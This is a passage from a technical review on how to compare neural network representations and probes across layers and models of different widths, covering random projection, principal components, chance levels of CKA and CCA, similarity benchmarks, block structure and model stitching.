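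The smaller probe needed less than a hundredth as many labels at a width of 8,192 as at 896. Extra weights alone would have had the opposite effect. If the classes were equally separable in every model and the noise equally strong on every unit, the probe would have needed about nine times as many labels at the larger width. Truth must therefore be much easier to read in the larger models, by enough to outweigh any increase in labels caused by the extra weights.

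For a given model, which probe did better depended on the number of labels. With 32 labels on the 72B model, the smaller probe's area under the curve was 0.28 higher than the larger probe's. The larger probe first outperformed the smaller one at about 10,000 labels on the three largest models and about 32,000 on the others. With a million labels, it led by 0.08 on the 0.5B model and by less than 0.005 on the two largest.

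### Is width the cause?

Wu and Wei did not vary width separately from the rest of the model. In Qwen2.5, width grows roughly as the 0.44th power of the number of parameters, and depth mostly grows too. The formula for labels fitted the 200 measurements from all five families almost as well when they replaced the number of parameters with width (a typical error of 0.024 instead of 0.023). When they predicted the lowest error of models left out of the fit, width did better than the number of parameters on the truth task and very slightly worse over all six tasks. The number of layers was the worst predictor in both cases. We cannot determine from these fits whether width or some other aspect of size is responsible.

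One pair of models, Qwen2.5-14B and 32B, has the same width of 5,120 units per layer. On the five tasks other than the truth task, the larger probe needed fewer labels on the 32B model for every target error that either model reached. On the truth task, the 32B model needed more labels to reach an error of 0.15 (6,800 against 3,700) but fewer to reach 0.10 (9,900 against 17,000). So a larger model can allow better probes without being wider. However, this probe reads every layer, so it also has a third more weights on the 32B model.

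Checkpoints from OLMo-3 7B's training provide stronger evidence, because they all have the same width, depth and number of parameters. With a million labels, the smaller probe's error on the truth task was 0.286 after 10,000 training steps and 0.111 in the released model. At the rate error falls with size in the OLMo-3 family, the same improvement would take nearly five doublings of model size. What a network has learned can therefore change probe error greatly even when width is fixed. This doesn't rule out an additional effect of width, but it means that a trend across model sizes is no evidence for one.

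Wu and Wei also tried larger classifiers, or heads, on the layer that the smaller probe reads. Adding a hidden layer of 16, 64 or 256 units lowered the area under the curve by 0.001 to 0.004 on average over 13 models. Extra nonlinear capacity does not help on this task, at least with a million labels. The test doesn't measure how much extra capacity hurts when labels are scarce, and it adds units to the probe rather than to the layer it reads.

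They also tested low-rank heads, which first map the layer to 4, 16 or 64 dimensions and then map those to a single score. In 201 of 210 cases, the result was within two standard errors of the ordinary linear probe. This had to be close, because both maps are linear. If R is the first map and v holds the weights of the second, the score is

v · (Rx) = (Rᵀv) · x

which is an ordinary linear probe with weights Rᵀv. By choosing R and v, one can produce any weight vector, even with a single intermediate dimension. A low-rank head with one output is therefore exactly as flexible as a linear probe, and any difference in accuracy comes from training. Hewitt and Liang's rank limit does restrict a probe, because theirs had 45 outputs.

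Wu and Wei ran no control tasks. Probing an untrained copy of each Qwen2.5 model would show how much of the fall in error comes from the extra random features in wider and deeper networks. To isolate the effect of width, one would also have to train models of different widths with the same depth and training data.

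## Reducing representations to a common dimension

One direct way to compare representations of different widths is to reduce them to the same number of columns before computing a score. One can project each onto random directions, keep its largest principal components, or keep a random subset of its units. Every reduction discards some information, however, and representations of equal width can still have different chance levels. Dividing the score by the width instead takes less computation and leaves the representations unchanged.

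### Random projection

A Gaussian random projection multiplies the n × p representation by a p × k matrix of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and variance 1/k, so each new column is a random weighted sum of all the original units. The squared distance between the projected representations of two inputs equals the original squared distance on average, with a relative standard deviation of √(2/k).

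The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma says how large k must be to preserve all the distances at once. In the version that Dasgupta and Gupta proved in 2003, some linear map takes n points to k dimensions and changes every squared distance by at most a fraction ε, provided that

k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3)

A random projection to k dimensions can preserve the squared distances between n points to within a factor of 1 ± ε if k ≥ 4 ln n / (ε²/2 − ε³/3). This is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss bound. For 1,024 points, it requires about 1,600 dimensions at 20% distortion and about 5,900 at 10%. The bound does not depend on the original width, and a million points need only twice as many dimensions as a thousand. The proof guarantees only a 1/n probability that a given projection succeeds, but for 1,024 points at 20% distortion, raising k from 1,600 to about 2,130 increases the guaranteed probability to 99%.

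Most current language models have fewer than 5,900 units per layer, so the 10% guarantee is useless for them. Keeping the layer at its original width preserves the distances exactly and takes fewer columns.

Random projection can change nearest neighbors even when it roughly preserves every distance. In a layer of 4,096 independent units with equal variance, squared distances vary by only about 2%, and projection to k = 1,024 dimensions adds an error of about 4%. The correlation between the old and new squared distances is about √(k/(k + d)), where d is the effective dimension. This correlation is 0.45 for this layer and 0.98 for the earlier 4,096-unit layer with an effective dimension of 40. Random projection is therefore suitable for measuring neighbor overlap only when k is far above the effective dimension.

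Projection also saves memory. *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models* (Mehta and Bonner, 2026) compares image classifiers with brain recordings. The first layer of its main network has 290,400 activations per image. To find the best-matching layer, Mehta and Bonner projected every layer with more than 4,096 activations down to 4,096. They then computed that layer's final similarity score at full width on other images. The projection could make them choose a slightly worse layer, but it adds no error to the score they report.

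### Equal width, unequal chance levels

The chance level of biased CKA depends on the effective dimension, and projection does not make that equal. A Gaussian projection leaves the total variance T unchanged on average but adds about T²/k to the sum of squared eigenvalues. Dividing by T² gives the new effective dimension d′:

1/d′ ≈ 1/d + 1/k

A small sample of inputs lowers the measured dimension in the same way, with n in place of k. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (2025) proposes a corrected estimator of the participation ratio for data with few inputs and few recorded units.

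In the transformer that Oskin measured, the effective dimension is about 10 at a middle layer and at least 70 at the last layer. Projecting both layers from 768 to k = 384 columns gives about 9.7 and 59, so they still differ by a factor of six. The two layers have equal chance levels only if k is far below both effective dimensions, but a projection that small destroys most of the structure.

The next table shows the effect of reducing two kinds of 4,096-unit layer to 1,024 columns. The chance level is the biased CKA expected between two unrelated layers of the same kind, with 1,024 inputs. For the random subset, we assume that each direction is spread evenly over the units.

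| Reduction | Effective dimension, ten dominant directions | Chance level | Effective dimension, equal variances | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 0.04 | 4,096 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian projection | 38 | 0.04 | 819 | 0.44 |
| Largest principal components | 16 | 0.01 | 1,024 | 0.50 |
| Random subset of units | 39 | 0.04 | 1,024 | 0.50 |

The chance level of canonical correlation analysis (CCA) depends on the number of columns, not on the effective dimension, so giving representations equal widths equalizes it. But random projection also lowers the maximum score. Two identical layers of 4,096 units with equal variance, projected separately to 1,024 columns, have a mean squared correlation of only 0.25 even with unlimited inputs, because the two projections keep different directions. Principal components suit CCA better, since identical layers have identical components.

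Debiased CKA has the same problem with its ceiling. Independent Gaussian projections of two layers multiply their true CKA by about

1 / √((1 + d₁/k) × (1 + d₂/k))

This resembles the loss from recording only some of a network's units. Using the same matrix for both layers would avoid it when the layers are identical, but layers of different width need different matrices.

The earlier example of two layers that share 500 directions shows what projection does to the dependence on width. Here are the debiased scores for that pair at both widths, next to those for two identical layers:

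| Columns after projection | 500 shared directions, width 1,024 | 500 shared directions, width 4,096 | Identical layers, effective dimension 40 | Identical layers, effective dimension 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.51 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,024 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 0.20 |
| 256 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.06 |

Strong projection makes the score respond almost equally to the 500 shared directions at both widths, which neither debiasing nor permutation calibration achieves. But it also makes the highest possible score depend heavily on the effective dimension. If two identical layers have evenly spread variance, a researcher who projects them to 256 columns would conclude that they have little in common.

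### Principal components

Keeping the k largest principal components preserves as much variance as any k directions can. This works well for CKA, which depends mostly on those components. In the 4,096-unit layer with ten dominant directions, the top 1,024 components hold only 62% of the variance, yet their CKA with the full layer is 0.999. This high CKA doesn't show that the discarded components were unimportant, because a probe for a property in the low-variance directions could fall from perfect accuracy to chance when those components are removed.

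The components should be fitted on a larger sample than the one used for the comparison. With 1,024 inputs, a centered representation has at most 1,023 components with nonzero variance, so reducing a 4,096-unit layer to 1,024 components fitted on those same inputs removes nothing. Every rotation-invariant score stays the same, and the chance level remains 0.80.

Principal components also replace the original units with new axes, which matters for any analysis of individual units. *Geometric Stability* (Raju, 2026) measures how evenly a representation's structure is spread over its units. Its stability score is calculated by splitting the units into random halves, computing the cosine distance between every pair of inputs in each half, and taking the rank correlation between the two sets of distances. The score is close to 1 when both halves rank the distances similarly.

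Raju altered the representations of models for text, images, proteins and other data, and compared this stability score with the CKA between the original and altered versions. The rank correlation between the two was 0.75 over 1,278 cases of random projection, unit subsets, unit selection and added noise, but −0.47 over 948 cases of reduction to principal components. For vision models, keeping 300 components gave a CKA of 0.972 with the original, but stability fell from 0.73 to −0.14.

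Changing the axes can lower stability by itself, so the drop does not show that the discarded components mattered. In a synthetic example with 64 units, Raju rotated the representation onto its principal components without discarding any. CKA with the original stayed at 1, but stability fell from 0.90 to about zero because each component now held separate information and the two halves no longer agreed. The positive correlation pools several kinds of change, so it does not measure the effect of random projection alone.

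CKA and neighbor overlap based on Euclidean distance do not depend on the choice of axes. For scores that do, such as those based on Manhattan distance, one can map the k components back to the original units. Mehta and Bonner did this because their distance measure, one minus the correlation across units, also depends on the axes.

They also varied k, comparing a network trained on a few broad image classes with one trained on 1,000 classes while keeping between 1 and 50 components of each. With three or more components, the coarsely trained network matched human brain responses and similarity judgments better, so its advantage does not come from a difference in the number of components. However, for both networks they used the layer that was best for the coarsely trained one, which may have favored it.

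### Random subsets of units

Taking a random subset of units is the simplest reduction. It keeps the original units, so it suits questions about individual units or how redundant they are. The information lost depends on how the network distributes it across units. If a difference between two classes is spread evenly over 4,096 units, a random subset of 1,024 retains a quarter of the squared distance between the classes. If the difference is in a single unit, the subset has a 75% chance of missing it.

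Trained networks seem to be closer to the even case, at least for image classification. Raju trained linear probes on 100 random halves of the units in each of 170 vision models, using six datasets. Among three generations of DINO models, the standard deviation of accuracy across the halves averaged between 0.05 and 1.0 percentage points, depending on the generation and dataset, so the choice of units made little difference. This small variation does not show how much accuracy the probes lost from using only half the units, since every subset could lose the same amount.

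Comparing several random subsets is still necessary when the gap between two models is small. If the standard deviation across subsets is one point, a half-point gap could come from the choice of subset.

### A random baseline for learned compression

Random projection can also serve as a baseline when the network itself reduces a layer's width. CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, ends with a learned projection that reduces 1,024 columns to 768 in one version and 768 to 512 in another. In *Beyond Compression*, Kitessa and Zhao (2026) tested whether this learned projection loses more information about an image's fine and coarse detail than a random projection to the same width.

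They divided the detail in each image into 12 bands of spatial frequency and trained a penalized linear probe to predict the share of energy in each band. On ImageNet, the average correlation between predicted and true values fell from 0.520 to 0.518 in the wider version and from 0.568 to 0.562 in the narrower one. Twenty random projections of the same layer to the same width gave nearly the same loss, so the drop comes from the reduction in width rather than from CLIP's training on captions.

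The baseline differs for DINOv2 because the model's width stays at 768. The random matrix is therefore square and only rotates the representation, which cannot change the predictions of a linear probe with a penalty on squared weights, so the baseline loss is zero. When Kitessa and Zhao compared the average over image patches with the model's summary token, the correlation fell from 0.595 to 0.508, and the whole drop reflects the difference between the two representations.

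### Dividing by the number of dimensions

Dividing a score by the width makes sense when the score is a total that grows in proportion to the number of columns, such as squared Euclidean distance between independent units, or shared information. Suppose one model predicts every direction of another's representation with a squared correlation of 0.9, and the directions are independent and Gaussian. The shared information is 1,179 nats (the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits) at a width of 1,024 and 4,716 nats at 4,096, but 1.15 nats per dimension at both widths.

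If the model instead predicts only ten directions this well, it shares 11.5 nats at either width, and dividing by width makes the wider representation look four times worse. Whether to divide therefore depends on whether we want to measure how much two models share or what fraction of a representation one model can predict.

*When is an Embedder More Promising than Another?* (Darrin, Formont et al., 2024) ranks embedding models by an information score of this type. For each model, the paper estimates how much its embedding of an input reduces uncertainty about another model's embedding of the same input, then takes the median over all the other models. For text embeddings, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 with average performance on 56 tasks. Wide targets can give larger information totals because they have more columns to predict. Dividing each total by the target's width removes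 that advantage, and taking the median also limits the influence of a few very wide targets.

Dividing by width overcorrects quantities that grow more slowly than width. In the earlier example of a layer whose variances fall as 1/i, the effective dimension rises as width grows from 1,024 to 4,096 units, but the effective dimension per unit falls from 0.033 to 0.012. CKA and neighbor overlap are not totals, so there is no reason to divide them by width.

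### Adding columns without information

One can also match dimensions by widening the narrow representation with columns that contain no new information. Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used this control in *TriLens* for a probe that detects false answers from language models. At each layer, they decoded three internal signals into probabilities for the next word and recorded how uncertain each prediction was. Gemma-2-9B has 42 layers, so the probe received 126 numbers, or 42 when it used only one signal.

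On one benchmark, a linear probe on a single signal had an area under the ROC curve of 0.7970. Repeating that signal three times to get 126 columns also gave 0.7970, while using the three different signals gave 0.8963. Across all 12 combinations of model and benchmark, repetition changed this area by at most 0.0001.

The control rules out the number of columns as an explanation. It does not rule out the probe's capacity, because copies add no linearly independent columns. A stricter control would keep the first signal and shuffle the other two across inputs. The shuffled signals would add independent columns with realistic distributions but no information about the answers.

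The stricter control would probably have led to the same conclusion here. With 8,000 training examples, the earlier accuracy formula suggests that 84 columns of noise would lower the area under the curve by less than a point, far less than the ten points gained from the real signals. The distinction matters much more for a layer with thousands of units and few labels. Yang and colleagues also reduced the three signals to the width of one, using principal components among other methods, and the advantage remained.

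### When width is part of the difference

All these reductions may remove the difference the comparison was meant to measure, because width may be part of what a model achieves. A wider layer can represent more features with less interference between them, and later layers use all of its columns.

Reducing layers to a common width can reverse their ranking, as the earlier probe example shows. With 5,000 labels and a strong penalty, the probe was 97% accurate on the 1,024-unit layer and 99% accurate on the 4,096-unit layer, where the classes are farther apart. Randomly projecting the wide layer to 1,024 columns halves the distance between the classes and lowers accuracy to 88%, so the wide layer now scores below the narrow one despite separating the classes better. The penalty had already limited overfitting from the extra weights, so the projection only removed signal.

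Evidence from language models supports the same conclusion, though it does not compare models of different width. In *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning*, Yu, Kong and colleagues (2026) trained probes to detect properties such as whether a person in a story acted intentionally. They also trained probes after projecting every layer of five models to 64 random dimensions, and the full-width probes generally did better. They rightly treat the projection as a test of compression rather than a chance baseline, because 64 random combinations of units still contain some of the original information.

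Comparing reduced representations is appropriate for measuring how much two models represent in a fixed number of dimensions, for example when a search index can store only 256 numbers per document. Even then, projecting a wide model's representation to 256 dimensions does not show what the model would have learned with 256 units. A network trained with 256 units can use them for the most useful features, while a random projection mixes useful and useless features together.

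## Testing the scores on networks of different width

There is no reference value for how similar two networks are, so researchers test similarity scores on cases where they have independent reasons to expect one pair of networks to score higher than another. Some reasons come from how the researchers built the networks, as when two networks differ only in their random starting weights. Others come from the networks' behavior, such as how much two networks differ in accuracy. Most of these tests compare networks of the same width.

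### Matching layers between two networks

Kornblith and colleagues trained ten convolutional networks with the same architecture on CIFAR-10, each starting from different random weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer of another and counted how often the two were at the same position. They repeated the test on ten transformers trained to translate English into German, recording activations at four places in each of 12 sublayers.

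| Score | Correct matches, convolutional networks | Correct matches, transformers (range over four places) |
|---|---|---|
| CCA, mean correlation | 1.4% | 85.3–94.9% |
| CCA, mean squared correlation | 10.6% | 87.8–95.3% |
| SVCCA, mean correlation | 9.9% | 75.9–89.5% |
| PWCCA | 11.1% | 87.0–96.1% |
| Linear regression | 45.4% | 36.9–83.7% |
| Linear CKA | 99.3% | 73.6–95.6% |
| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.2 × median distance | 80.6% | 70.5–76.5% |
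| Gaussian CKA, bandwidth 0.4 × median distance | 99.1% | 89.1–98.1% |

The convolutional networks have nine layers, so guessing a layer at random or always picking the same one would be right 11% of the time. The four CCA scores in the table did no better, and the plain mean correlation did far worse, which suggests that something biased it toward the wrong layers.

Differences in width within each network are a likely cause. The first two layers each have 16,384 units (16 channels of 32 × 32 positions), while the last convolutional layer has 2,304. With the 50,000 training images, the chance level of the mean squared correlation is 0.33 for any comparison that involves one of the first two layers, but 0.05 for two copies of the last convolutional layer. A late layer can therefore score higher against an early layer than against its true counterpart. In the transformers, all sublayers have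 the same width, so every candidate has the same chance level, and CCA matched layers about as well as CKA did. This contrast is expected from the chance levels, although the two kinds of network also differ in other ways.

In this test, width varies between layers but not between networks. Kornblith and colleagues also report that CKA finds corresponding layers in networks of different width and architecture, but they support this with plots of the scores rather than a matching accuracy.

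Layer matching also depends only on the order of the scores. If widening both networks raised every score by 0.1, the most similar layer would stay the same. CKA's 99.3% accuracy is good evidence that it ranks layers correctly at a fixed width, but no evidence that a score of 0.8 between two wide networks means the same as 0.8 between two narrow ones.

### Comparing scores with behavior

Layer matching assumes that networks trained from different random seeds are essentially the same. In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) started from that assumption but replaced it with measured behavior. They wanted a score to respond to changes that affect what a network can do (sensitivity) but not to other changes (specificity).

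Besides CKA and CCA, they tested the orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining gap. If X and Y are centered and scaled so that their squared entries add up to 1, the squared distance is

2 − 2 × (sum of the singular values of XᵀY)

The numerator of CKA is the sum of the squares of the same singular values, so CKA gives the largest ones more weight.

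PWCCA failed a specificity test. In pairs of BERT models with different seeds, it measured a larger distance between the two versions of layer 7 than between layer 7 and any other layer of the same network. CKA failed a sensitivity test, in which Ding and colleagues deleted the smallest principal components of BERT's last layer until the change, as measured by each metric, exceeded the typical difference between two seeds. CKA reached that point only after they had deleted 97% of the components, when a sentiment probe's accuracy had fallen from 80% to 63% (chance is 50%). The Procrustes distance reached it at about 85% (70% accuracy) and PWCCA at about 55% (75% accuracy).

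They then built larger tests. In each, they took the representation with the best performance on some task as a reference, and measured its distance to all the others. The result is the rank correlation between those distances and the differences in performance:

| What varies | Performance measure | Width | Procrustes | CKA | PWCCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT layer and seed | Probe, question answering | 768 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.76 |
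| BERT layer and seed | Probe, sentiment | 768 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Components deleted and seed | Probe, sentiment | 1 to 768 | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Accuracy on HANS | 768 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on antonyms | 512 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| Pretraining and fine-tuning seeds | Accuracy on numbers | 512 | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| ResNet-14 layer and seed | Probe, CIFAR-100 | Differs by layer | 0.49 | 0.51 | – |
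| ResNet-14 layer and seed | Probe, house numbers | Differs by layer | 0.36 | 0.37 | – |
| ResNet-14 seed | Accuracy on corrupted images | Same in each comparison | 0.06 | 0.04 | – |

The HANS results complicate the assumption behind layer matching. HANS is a set of sentence pairs on which common shortcuts fail. Accuracy on the part used here ranged from 0 to nearly 60% across fine-tuning seeds, so networks that differ only in their seed can behave very differently. PWCCA, which responds most to the seed, tracked those differences best.

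Ding and colleagues recommend the Procrustes distance as the most consistent of the three metrics, but none of their tests compares two networks of different width. Width varies only between the layers of ResNet-14 and in the test that deletes components from a layer. They could not compute PWCCA for the ResNet-14 layers because there were more units than images.

The Procrustes distance is no safer than biased CKA when width varies. Gröger and colleagues point out that its chance level also depends on width. For two unrelated layers of p independent units with equal variance, the sum of the singular values is about 0.85 × √(p/n) when p is well below the number of inputs, n. With 10,000 inputs, the squared distance is about 1.8 at a width of 128 and 1.5 at 1,024.

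### A benchmark of 24 measures

In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) ran 24 similarity measures through six tests on graph, language and vision models. Two tests correlate similarity with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions among networks that differ only in their seed. Three others compare groups of networks trained differently, checking whether networks from the same group score as more similar. The groups differ in how many training labels are random, how reliable an artificial shortcut in the data is, or how much the training inputs were altered. The last test checks whether similarity falls as two layers of one network get farther apart.

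No measure did well on every type of network. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and 11th for graph networks. The best measure for vision models was Jaccard similarity, a variant of neighbor overlap that divides the number of shared neighbors by the number of inputs on at least one of the two lists.

The benchmark includes models of several sizes, such as ResNet18 and ResNet101, but it never compares one size with another. Five of the six tests therefore hold width fixed. The exception is the test of layer order, and only in convolutional networks. These are the rank correlations between similarity and closeness of layers for one model of each kind:

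| Measure | GraphSAGE (equal widths) | BERT (equal widths) | ResNet18 (widths differ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| SVCCA | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Procrustes | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| Jaccard similarity | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| CKA | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Representational similarity analysis | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

PWCCA orders the layers perfectly when they have equal widths and almost fails when they don't, much as in the layer-matching test. But the two cases also differ in how the representations were processed. Klabunde and colleagues had to resize the feature maps in ResNet18 to a common resolution. For measures that need more inputs than units, they also treated positions in the image as extra inputs and kept one position in 49. They call this processing suboptimal, and it could account for part of the drop.

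### Are wider networks more alike?

Both CCA and CKA have been used to test the claim that wider networks learn more similar representations. In both cases, the ratio of width to sample size could in principle have produced the trend.

Morcos and colleagues scaled every layer of a convolutional network by factors from 0.25 to 7, so the final layer had between 128 and 3,584 filters. They averaged each filter's output over all positions in the image and compared five networks at each size on CIFAR-10 training images. The PWCCA distance, which is 1 minus the similarity, fell from about 0.47 for the narrowest networks to about 0.28 for the widest.

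The comparison used only 128 random filters at every size, so the chance level stayed at about 0.04, assuming the comparison used all 50,000 images. With all the filters, the chance level would have risen to about 0.23, an increase as large as the whole reported trend.

Untrained networks also become more alike as they get wider, but the distance between them fell only from about 0.67 to 0.63, so most of the trend appears only with training.

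Width itself may not be what makes the networks more similar. Wider networks were also more accurate, and the correlation between test accuracy and PWCCA distance was −0.96. A network that fits the training images well has a final layer that mostly separates the ten classes, so two such layers will be similar. Comparing wide and narrow networks at the same accuracy would separate the effect of width from that of accuracy.

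Kornblith and colleagues found the same trend with linear CKA. They gave every convolutional layer of a network the same number of channels, varied that number, and compared ten networks at each width on the CIFAR-10 test set. CKA approached 1 as width increased, and it leveled off at fewer channels for early layers than for late ones.

With ten channels, the first layer has 10,240 units, more than the 10,000 test images, so CCA would give every pair a perfect score there. CKA was also biased, but probably too little to matter. The bias could raise a true CKA of 0.70 to a measured 0.95 only if both layers had an effective dimension of about 50,000, which is implausible for natural images.

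Random features are a more serious concern because the width experiment included no untrained networks. A filter in the first layer receives only 27 numbers (a 3 × 3 patch in three colors), so a modest number of random filters captures most of the information in a patch. Early layers could therefore level off first even without training.

Neither explanation is complete, because they also found that networks were generally more similar to others of the same width than to the widest network. Random features would give the opposite result. With inputs of effective dimension 40, a random layer of 128 units has a CKA of 0.76 with another of the same width but 0.87 with a very wide one. The chance level of biased CKA is also higher between a narrow layer and a wide one than between two narrow ones. Networks of a given width must therefore learn something in common that the widest network represents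 differently, although this does not show how much of the rise toward 1 comes from learning.

Agreement about classes could also raise CKA. Kornblith and colleagues computed CKA separately within each class for one of their networks and got values similar to those for all images together. This is reassuring, but each class has only a tenth of the images, which raises the CKA expected by chance and may hide part of any drop.

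### Blocks of nearly identical layers

Results with debiased CKA conflict with the simple claim. In *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020) trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with up to ten times the standard width or up to 164 layers, using ten seeds for each architecture. They averaged unbiased estimates over batches of 256 test images, so neither width nor batch size inflates the scores.

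In the larger networks, many consecutive layers had almost the same representation. These layers form a bright square on a grid that shows the CKA of every pair of layers. Nguyen and colleagues call this square the block structure. The block structure depends on a network's size relative to its training set. With less training data, it also appeared in narrower networks.

The layers in the block contribute little to the network's accuracy. Linear probes hardly improved from the start of the block to its end, and removing layers from the middle stage had little effect on the network's accuracy. Removing the same layers from networks without a block did reduce accuracy.

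Two large networks with different seeds both had a block, but the layers in one block were very dissimilar to those in the other. In small networks without a block, layers were about as similar between seeds as within one network. The wider networks were therefore less alike in these layers, even though they were more accurate. Networks with 38 layers reached 95.7% accuracy at ten times the standard width and 93.8% at the standard width.

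A single principal component explains both the similarity within a network and the dissimilarity between networks. In the block, the first component holds most of the variance and stays nearly the same from layer to layer. CKA therefore depends almost entirely on whether the first components of two layers match. Two networks can score near zero even if they agree on everything else, as in the earlier example of layers that match on all but their ten largest directions. When Nguyen and colleagues removed the first component from every layer, the block almost disappeared.

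The cause was a small group of images. In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found that most images have a small value on the first component, while a few have values orders of magnitude above the median. These dominant images look alike, but what they share depends on the seed. In one network they had blue backgrounds, and in another with the same architecture they had white ones. A plain blue image activated the first network more strongly than the photographs, and a plain white image had much less effect on it.

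Removing the most dominant 10% of the images used to compare layers eliminated the block in all three networks tested, without any change to the networks. In one of them, removing 1% was enough. Varying the colors of the training images also weakened the block, and penalizing the first component during training eliminated it without reducing accuracy on new images.

The two findings about width are therefore compatible. Morcos and colleagues compared the final layer using a score that is less dominated by a single component, whereas the conflicting result comes from layers where a few images determine CKA. Recomputing CKA without those images would show whether wide networks trained from different seeds represent the remaining images similarly.

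### Stitching networks together

Model stitching tests similarity by behavior instead of geometry. It connects the first layers of network A to the last layers of network B with a small trainable layer, and trains only that layer. If the combined network is nearly as accurate as B, B's later layers can use A's representation. The connecting layer can have different numbers of inputs and outputs, so the networks can differ in width.

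Width also affects stitching. A linear connection between two 1,024-unit layers has about a million weights, and one between two 4,096-unit layers has 17 million, so a connection between wider layers has more freedom to solve the task by itself. At the last hidden layer, the connection and B's classifier are both linear, so together they form a linear probe on A. If B's class weights are linearly independent, the connection can produce any such probe, so high accuracy shows only that A separates the classes. Stitching in an untrained copy of A at each width would measure how much the connection achieves without a learned representation.

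### What a retest of the width claim would need

Recent work has applied corrections to the related question of convergence between vision and language models. Shi and colleagues preregistered a test of width, reduced every model's representations to 128 principal components, and concluded that width did not drive the trend they studied. The reduction equalizes the number of columns but not the effective dimension. The test also compares models that differ in much more than width, so it cannot show whether widening a network makes it more similar to other networks of its kind.

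A direct test would be to train networks that differ only in width and seed, then compare them on new images with debiased CKA. The comparison should be repeated at each width with untrained copies, and the analysis repeated without the dominant images. Some of the wider networks should be trained only until they match the accuracy of the narrower ones. Ten seeds give 45 pairs per width, but the pairs aren't independent because each network appears in nine of them, so the error bars should be computed by leaving out one network at a time.

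Debiased CKA can still rise with width even when the shared content stays the same, so the test also needs a measure of how much two networks share. One option is to predict each principal component of one network from the other by penalized regression and count the components that the regression predicts well on new images.

One can test a score on a case with a known answer by adding 3,072 random units to a trained layer of 1,024 units and having the next layer ignore them. The network's output stays the same. If all the units are independent and have equal variance, CKA between the original and widened layers is 0.5 with unlimited inputs, while the mean squared canonical correlation is 1. If the original layer instead has an effective dimension of 40 and the new units have the same total variance as that layer, CKA is 0.99. Whether 0.5 is an error depends on whether one wants to compare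 everything a layer contains or only what the network uses.
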